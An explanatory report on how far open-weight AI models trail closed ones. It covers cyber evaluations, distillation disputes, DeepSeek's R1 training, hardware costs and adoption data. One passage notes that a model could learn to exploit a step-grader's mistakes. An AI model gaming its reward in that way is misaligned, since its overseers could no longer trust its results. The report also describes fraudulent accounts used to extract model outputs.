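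The second kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. AISI describes one in detail, with 32 steps across about 20 machines, that it estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long task. It is also less confident in these results than in the others because it has only a few such networks.

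Together these tests gave AISI its estimate of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so on AISI's measure the gap has narrowed. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks gives a similar figure for a later model. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that open models lost ground after July.

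Open models also lag by about this much on a task that few developers are likely to have trained for. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

The furniture test uses 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture. If each photograph counts as one question, chance alone could move a score of 80% by about ten points in either direction. Models were gaining about five points a month, so ten points is about two months of progress, and the seven-month lag could easily be five or nine months. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because photographs of the same piece of furniture are not independent questions.

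The lags in these two very different areas are both about seven months, longer than the average on general indices, which suggests that open models are better at what the popular benchmarks cover than at other things. Coding is the clearest case. Doubleword's *Prediction*, an analysis on a company blog, calculated lags separately for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other measures the lag grew moderately. A developer who wants a coding assistant therefore faces a quite different gap from a bank that needs a model to get its facts right, and a single average doesn't describe either gap well.

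### Is the gap closing?

Opinions differ on whether the lag is shrinking because the data series show different trends. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and had fallen to between about 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. AISI also finds that the lag has narrowed. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has grown since on both kinds of test. Raschka's lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

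Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* judged that Kimi K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months, with six as his best guess. He also noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which suggests it was about as good as expected for a Chinese model by July 2026.

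Extending any of these trends is risky. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and open models close that gap by about 0.075 of a doubling a month. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then pull ahead. However, both rates are based on a small number of models over a short period, so they may not hold that long.

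Extending the trend on a single index can give a badly wrong forecast, as Doubleword showed in June 2026. Its extrapolation had the lag reaching zero on December 3, 2026. Doubleword had good reason not to take that date seriously, because the same analysis found that the average lag over all 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3.

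The gap could also widen. In late November Tom's Hardware suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, as the United States restricts the rental of chips abroad and closed developers make distillation harder. No index had yet measured a lag that long for the newest models.

The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. As thezvi wrote of Kimi K3, "the months are denser now", and Raschka's figures support this. The best closed model passed a score of 323 on June 9 and 337 on September 1, and by December 3 it stood at 368. Counting the jump on June 9, the top score rose by at least 14 points in the first 84 days and by up to 31 in the next 93. The exact split is uncertain because a new model can score well above the level it passes, but an open model three months behind in December probably trailed by more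 than one three months behind in the summer.

Open-weight models now follow closed ones more quickly than when Meta took 23 months to copy GPT-3. Since 2024, on most general measures, people have been able to download a model as good as a given closed one within about a year, and often within six months. For wider use, a lack of comparable weights therefore seldom holds anyone back for long, unless they need the very latest abilities or one of the skills in which open models are weak. The figures are much less informative about the frontier, because they measure how fast others follow a closed developer's advance, and no open-weight model has yet held a clear lead over all closed ones.

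The figures also don't show how long the next catch-up will take. A lag is measured back from an existing open model, so a closed model's advance isn't counted until an open model matches it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from just before those jumps, and AISI warned that the 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

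## Why followers catch up, and what that shows

How soon open-weight developers can match the latest advances depends on how they caught up before with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To stay within months of the leaders, developers with so much less compute have to get more out of each chip or learn from work that others have paid for.

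### What followers can borrow

The easiest thing for followers to learn from a leader is that something is possible. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public.

Knowing what works also saves money, because most of the cost of developing a new model comes from finding that out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. A follower that knew exactly what to do could avoid the other 90% of that spending. In practice, followers still have a lot to work out, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

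Papers and free code supply some of the missing details. Kimi K3 uses a new form of attention, the part of a model that lets it draw on earlier text. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* traces the idea to Gated Delta Networks, a late-2024 design that academics did much to develop. Moonshot says that because of this and other changes to the design and data, K2 would need about 2.5 times as much compute as K3 to reach the same result.

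Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example, but better pay draws many people from followers to leading companies. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms help followers too, but the leaders buy the same chips and read the same papers. If everyone gets twice as much from each chip, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold, and Epoch AI therefore doubts that such gains do much for followers in particular. They can still keep a follower only months behind. Suppose that capability depends on "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's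 effective compute will reach the leader's present level after

lag = ln k / ln g years.

If more chips contribute a factor of 4 a year and better methods a factor of 3, the combined yearly growth factor g is 12. A follower with a tenfold deficit is then about 11 months behind. If it can make up a factor of three by learning from the leader's models, the lag falls to just under 6 months. These growth rates are only illustrative, and real progress is much less smooth.

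### Distillation

Learning from the leader's models usually means distillation. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a weaker "student" model copies a stronger "teacher" model's probabilities. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it a probability q(v). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

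L = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher thinks the next word after "the patient is" should be "stable" with probability 60%, "improving" with 30% and "critical" with 10%, the student learns all three numbers at once.

Someone who sees only the teacher's text gets a single word w, perhaps "stable". The training objective is then

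L = −log q(w)

which is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that a model wrote the text. With enough samples the student would learn the same probabilities either way, because the teacher would write "improving" in 30% of them. But a long passage almost never recurs word for word, so the student normally gets one sample per context and learns less from it.

Closed developers don't give customers the full probabilities their models assign to each possible next token, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The current dispute is therefore about copying the text the models produce, which is also what most people now mean by "distillation", according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Even with the probabilities, the original model and the one trained on them would normally have to split text into the same tokens, though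 *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* describes ways around this.

Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher model can read all of its output probabilities. American developers learn from Chinese models as well. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling.

### How DeepSeek built R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and explained the idea behind it but not the method. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason. It published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but showed customers only summaries. OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems or how it graded the model's attempts.

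DeepSeek already had some of what it needed to build R1. In February 2024 it had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs relatively little compute, and it was building V3, the model it would train into R1. It still had to work out what to reward. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two approaches that failed. One was to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, but good steps were hard to define and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The other was to search through possible continuations, as a chess program does, but text has far too many to search.

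Checking only the final result worked better. To make an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model made 16 attempts at each, and a program rewarded correct answers in the required format. GRPO then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

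If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek had shown it no worked solutions, and it began to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps without anyone training it to do so directly. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek built R1 itself in four steps:

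1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

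DeepSeek previewed R1 on November 20, 2024, and released its weights on January 20, 2025. These dates were ten weeks and 130 days after the release of o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. That figure, like the $5.6 million for V3, leaves out earlier research. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train in total and guesses, much less confidently, that o1 took ten times as many. Nearly all of R1's compute went into V3, so if the guess is right, most of the saving came from training the base model with less compute, not from teaching reasoning more efficiently.

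OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing o1's hidden reasoning, then training on that reasoning. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though V3's training text came from the web and included some answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero supports DeepSeek's account, because no step in its training used solutions that could have been copied, and other groups soon reproduced the basic effect with much smaller models. OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model, but DeepSeek seems to have worked out most of the method itself.

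### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in a letter that DeepSeek was continuing to "free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese companies accessing the models through third-party services and combining the outputs with data cleaning and further training.

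Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

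In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Kimi K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On September 30, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

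These are competitors' accusations, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to named staff, which is fairly specific evidence. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, did not dispute the details in an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold China back.

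### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic says Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. Lambert disagrees, although he takes the volumes seriously. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He and his colleagues used about 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3, a fully open model from Ai2. He thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he does not think it was crucial.

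Lambert's main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A teacher's text can't replace those attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert places distillation mainly at the start of this process, where it gives the model a first set of examples in an unfamiliar field. He adds that the strongest teacher is often not the best one, as Olmo's developers found when they struggled to get good results from the most capable models and a smaller one often worked better. Beren similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that text from frontier models is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without it.

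Lambert may be too quick to call DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. By his own assumption about length, they would total between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. But DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading, which probably produced much less text.

In the most useful experiment on this question, DeepSeek trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on solutions that R1 had generated.

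| Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

Copying was more effective and much cheaper for anyone who already had a stronger model to copy. It worked less well for smaller students. A distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% on AIME. The larger student stayed below its teacher on both tests, so distillation alone would not have put it ahead.

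*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested closed models as teachers by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and bare answers, and 52–55% after training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11% after training on bare answers and only 12–16% after training on reasoning. This shows why closed developers hide their models' reasoning, but the large gain on GSM8K is misleading because the training probably drew out an ability the model nearly had already. Meta's own tuned version of the model scores about 78% on that test.

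Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. In one of its examples, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method.

The evidence about the models at the centre of the dispute is mostly circumstantial. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign of distillation, but could equally mean Moonshot concentrated on coding. thezvi thinks K3 learned partly from Claude, probably from Fable 5 in particular, but that this is far from a full explanation. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to matter, since Anthropic released it only 37 days before Moonshot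 announced K3. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says good measurements are missing. To get one, Moonshot would have to train K3 twice, with and without the disputed data, and publish both results.

### From fast following to "access does not limit progress"

Developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute repeatedly reach the leaders' level within months. Access to compute may still limit their progress, since one would expect a lag of months if it did. In the earlier illustration, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no other handicap trails by 11 months. If it doubled its compute and nobody else did, it would trail by about 8. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model.

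The successful followers also had considerable resources. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, far more than most universities have. People also tend to study the followers that succeeded. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Moonshot and Z.ai had recently improved faster than American laboratories on Artificial Analysis's index, but acknowledged choosing the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

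Fast following suggests that an idea is easy to repeat once someone has demonstrated it. That fits the view that insight is scarce, but it doesn't show who else could have had the idea. DeepSeek had GRPO and was building a strong base model before o1 appeared, so it might have arrived at reasoning models on its own a few months later. It might also have spent years on something else. In either case, it would have needed about the same 130 days to follow OpenAI.

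Epoch AI observes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which have a great deal of compute. These companies may have made the discoveries because they could run more experiments, hired better researchers, or were more willing to take risks, so their discoveries don't show that insight was all they needed.

If closed developers blocked distillation of their models, any change in the lag would show how much followers had relied on it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack the data of a company like ByteDance. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also expects that changes in distillation won't decide the balance between open and closed models. Even a complete block would not show how followers would do alone, because they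 would still have the leaders' published results.

### What an open-weight lead would show

If an open-weight model took the lead, its developer would have done something that no closed developer had shown to be possible. If that developer also had much less compute than its rivals, this would be good evidence that insight can make up for limited access.

Such a lead could have several explanations. A model distilled from another can surpass it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Closed developers might also have something better that they had not released, which is how scaling01 explains K3's apparent catch-up. The open-weight developer may also have plenty of chips. If Google published the weights of the best model, open models would immediately take the lead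 because Google was willing to release it. The most convincing case would be a developer with few chips whose model led on a broad range of unseen tests, and still led after its rivals' next releases.

Nothing like that has happened. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023, and their leading models in that period have been closed. Open-weight models have led on narrower measures. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked first for building web interfaces on Arena, where people compare two models' work and vote for the better one. That was a lead in a useful skill, at least in voters' judgment, and Moonshot achieved it with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

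In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a set of eight vision tasks, the best open-weight model at locating objects in images was Cosmos3-Super, which scored 87.0 against 81.6 for the best closed model. Closed models won six of the other tasks, by 3.8 to 8.4 points. Cosmos3-Super comes from Nvidia, which has plenty of chips.

Some leads depend on how the test is scored. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which models turn reports about hackers into rules for detecting them. At the benchmark's first stage, the median open-weight model beat the median closed one by 0.63 to 0.43 under the original scoring, but lost by 0.70 to 0.63 under the researchers' revised scoring. The best open-weight model still led at that stage, by 0.79 to 0.76, but the researchers warn that differences this small aren't enough to rank the models.

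## Who can run open-weight models, and who uses them

Open-weight developers may follow the leaders within months, but that widens the use of AI only if people can run the models and want to. A download supplies only the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into three parts. Resourcing means having the hardware and money to run a model. Technical usability is whether people can operate it, given their skills and the available interfaces and tools. Utility is whether the model serves their purpose. Poor documentation, for example, can limit what researchers do with a model even when it runs well.

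### How much memory a model needs

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The space they take up is

memory for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

because a byte has eight bits. Developers have usually trained models with 16 or 32 bits per parameter. People can often run a model with fewer by rounding its weights to coarser values, which engineers call quantization. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory by three quarters, usually at some cost in quality.

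A running model also needs memory beyond its weights, mainly for a cache that saves it from reprocessing the earlier text for every new word. As a rule of thumb, Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% to the size of the weights, though long texts can take more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits, and the cache for a text of the maximum length adds 123. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model at that length takes 12 of them. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $300,000, not including servers and electricity.

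The table applies the formula and the 20% rule to four models, assuming four bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Weights plus 20% | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card (32 GB) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 60 GB | 72 GB | One H100 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 452 GB | Six H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 21 H100s |

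Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This makes it faster but hardly reduces the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters.

Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights, so nobody can save much more memory by rounding them. The files on Moonshot's Hugging Face page total about 1.56 terabytes, 11% more than the formula gives. Part of the difference comes from the number format, which stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters. That raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to 1.49 terabytes. The rest is probably parameters that Moonshot kept at higher precision. Adding 20% to the published size gives 1.87 terabytes, which would require 24 H100s costing about $600,000.

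Hardware recommendations for K3 vary because serving many users takes more hardware than fitting the model into memory. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, puts the minimum at roughly 2 terabytes of memory and says that eight chips with 192 gigabytes each would barely hold the weights. NeuronFeed, summarising an updated version of Mozilla's report on open-source AI, gives a minimum of eight servers with eight GPUs each. Those 64 GPUs have several times the memory K3's weights need. The extra hardware presumably holds caches for many simultaneous users and speeds up replies.

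Running K3 for a small group could cost much less. One user on Moonshot's page recommended a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers from Nvidia, at about $100,000 including network equipment. The Sparks' memory is slow by data-centre standards, and the user had not yet got K3 running on such a cluster. Another user estimated $1 million to $1.5 million for a standalone cluster.

The same discussion shows that running K3 takes technical knowledge as well as money. The operator of a website about hardware for open models had told readers that eight H100s could run K3, but their combined 640 gigabytes of memory is too little. Another user explained why this was impossible and pointed out other errors in the guide. If someone who writes hardware guides can get this wrong, an ordinary company could easily buy the wrong machines.

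Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because training stores several additional numbers for each parameter it changes. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, four times what its weights take up at 16 bits. Some methods need less memory because they train a small set of added parameters and leave the originals unchanged, but the results are sometimes worse.

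### What fits on a gaming card

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, or 18 with working space, so it fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. At eight bits it would need about 36 gigabytes and would not fit. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* (2026) suggests a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at six bits, whose weights take up 26.3 gigabytes, leaving less than 6 for everything else.

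Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single card of this kind, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One model in its data, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. By July the best closed model, Grok 4, scored 87%.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Rounding the weights to fit the card may also reduce quality. Small models are better suited to science questions with short answers than to long tasks with tools. On Artificial Analysis's more demanding index in late 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored less than a third as high as Claude Fable 5.2. That gap doesn't convert directly into months, but someone limited to one gaming card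 is far from the frontier in the kinds of work the index covers.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's December 2025 model, GPT-5.2, on CAISI's overall index. If both the forecast and the comparison are right, frontier capability would take about two years to become available on that card. That is at least twice as long as Epoch AI's estimate, though Osman called his forecast conservative.

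### Renting the hardware

People can use an open-weight model without owning any of these chips. Hosting companies download the weights, run them on their own machines and charge by the token. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 in 2025 through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. GPT-5 was available there only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

For almost everyone, renting is much cheaper than owning the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek-V3 takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, costing $256,000. DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output, so the same money would buy about 233 billion tokens. A user who generated a million tokens a day would need more than 600 years to use them. Input tokens cost extra, but not enough to change the conclusion. Owning the hardware makes sense mainly for users who have a great deal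 of work for the model or data they can't send to anyone else.

Hosting by other companies also helps make up for a developer's shortage of chips. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argued that publishing weights lets a company like Moonshot spread its models even if it can't serve every user itself. The expert expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. Customers who use a hosted model lose some of the privacy and control of running a local copy, but they can move to another host and keep using the same weights, which users of a closed model usually can't do.

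Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that commercial hosting is too fragile a basis for wide access, because companies can withdraw a hosted service or change its terms. This risk seems more worrying for the largest models, which few companies have the machines to host, than for a model with 16 competing providers. They also call weights "inert" without computing power, further training, tools and an interface, and they want governments to pay for these as well as for training models. They are right that a hosted model still lacks much of what a finished product offers. ChatGPT's customers get search, file handling and regular updates, while a company that rents an open model by the token often has to add such features itself.

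### What developers report

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones. Among users of open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a working application rather than a trial. Among users of closed models, the figure was 63%.

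These percentages have different bases. Of all the developers surveyed, about 40% ran an open model in production (79% × 51%) and about 45% ran a closed one (71% × 63%). So slightly more developers used closed models in production, even though more used open models overall. The survey also counts every developer equally, whether they try a small model on a laptop or run a product that sends millions of requests a day to Claude.

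Users of open models most often complained about deploying and scaling them, keeping them up to date, and managing the infrastructure and its cost. Model performance was among the least common complaints. SlashData concludes that better hosting and software would increase production use more than better models would. But it asked only developers who were already using open models. Anyone who had tried one, found it too weak and gone back to a closed model would be among the 21% who used only closed models, and their reasons weren't counted. This makes the survey weaker evidence about why people avoid open models.

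Among the 954 professional developers in the sample, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in businesses with up to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would have pulled ahead with open models too. This is a good but not decisive argument against the simplest version of the access explanation. Large companies also tend to have stricter security reviews and purchasing rules, which could cancel out the advantage of having more engineers. They can also buy contracts and support directly from closed developers, which may explain their higher rate for closed models.

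### The savings that users passed up

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people neglect open models. It uses daily records from OpenRouter for May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue, and they cost roughly six times as much per token. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA. After adjustment for price and benchmark scores, open models had 63% to 88% less usage than closed ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

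To estimate what users could have saved, Nagle and Yue ran a simulation for June to August:

1. For each week, they took each closed model and looked for open models that were cheaper and scored higher on a given benchmark.
2. If they found several, they picked the one with the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of score to price, and calculated a separate result for each rule.
3. They moved all of the closed model's tokens to the chosen open model and multiplied those tokens by the difference in price.
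4. They added up the savings across all the closed models, did this separately for each of four benchmarks, and took a usage-weighted average of the four results.

The open-weight model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. GPT-4.1 was nevertheless used far more.

Across the whole marketplace, spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied that median to the entire market for model use in 2025, estimated at $35.1 billion, which gives savings of $24.8 billion. Their other estimates of the market's size give savings of up to $48.3 billion.

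The 70% figure describes price differences on OpenRouter reasonably well, but the $24.8 billion estimate is much weaker. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and the calculation assumes that everyone else behaved like its users. It also keeps prices fixed, although closed developers would surely have cut theirs if most of their customers had started to leave. A lower price per token may not even mean a lower price per task, because some models write far more text than others for the same answer. The simulation also leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users may value things the study could not observe, and they describe the savings as a measure of how much those things must be worth.

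They also estimated that if open models had not existed, their users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the market, because cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite could have replaced many of them. This suggests that some of the overpaying was unrelated to openness and happened because users kept using expensive models when newer, cheaper ones, some of them closed, would have done as well on the benchmarks.

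### How OpenRouter changed within a year

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has grown quickly since then. Nagle and Yue's average for mid-2025 was 21%. By late 2025 the share was about a third, according to *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, PaperAgent's summary of a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. A daily tracker, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), showed 40% in March 2026 and 60% in mid-June among the ten largest developers. The investor Tunguz calculated 69% that June, excluding models that couldn't be classed as open or closed. In July, the seven models with the most tokens all had open weights, according to NeuronFeed.

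Much of this was work that customers had not previously given to any model on the marketplace. They may have moved some work from closed models to open ones, but the daily tracker shows that closed models' tokens also increased between March and June, only more slowly.

The most obvious cause is that open models got better. In the first thirteen weeks of Tunguz's series, the best open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's index was 47.5% of the frontier score. In the last thirteen, ending in August 2026, it was 70.9%. Björkegren cites earlier work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that open models' share of one marketplace varied with their relative price and capability. This suggests that customers were comparing their options, not choosing only out of habit or prejudice.

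Cost probably mattered as well. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. It reports that volume going to Chinese models grew sevenfold from March to August. However, according to PaperAgent's summary, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage in 2025. Small discounts seem to have made little difference, but a model at a sixth of the price may have attracted customers once it was good enough for the job.

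### Tokens, requests, revenue and users

A majority of tokens doesn't make open models the most popular by other measures. If open models have a share s of tokens and cost r times as much per token as closed ones, then

open models' share of revenue = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models handle 20.7% of tokens at 15.7% of the price of closed models. That implies 3.9% of revenue, close to the 4.2% they measured. If open models' share of tokens rose to Tunguz's 69% and relative prices stayed the same, they would still bring in only about 26% of revenue. Mozilla says that open models have roughly a third of real-world use but 4% of revenue. It seems to have combined figures from two different periods, because at these prices a third of the tokens would bring in about 7%.

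Revenue gives more weight to work that people will pay a lot for. In August 2026 the average price on OpenRouter was about $0.50 per million tokens, while Claude Fable 5 cost $20, according to Tunguz. Weighted by tokens, the models people used scored about 23% below the frontier. Most tokens therefore went to work for which a cheaper, weaker model was good enough. Token or user counts are better measures of how widely people use open models, but revenue is a better guide to where customers think the best model is worth paying for.

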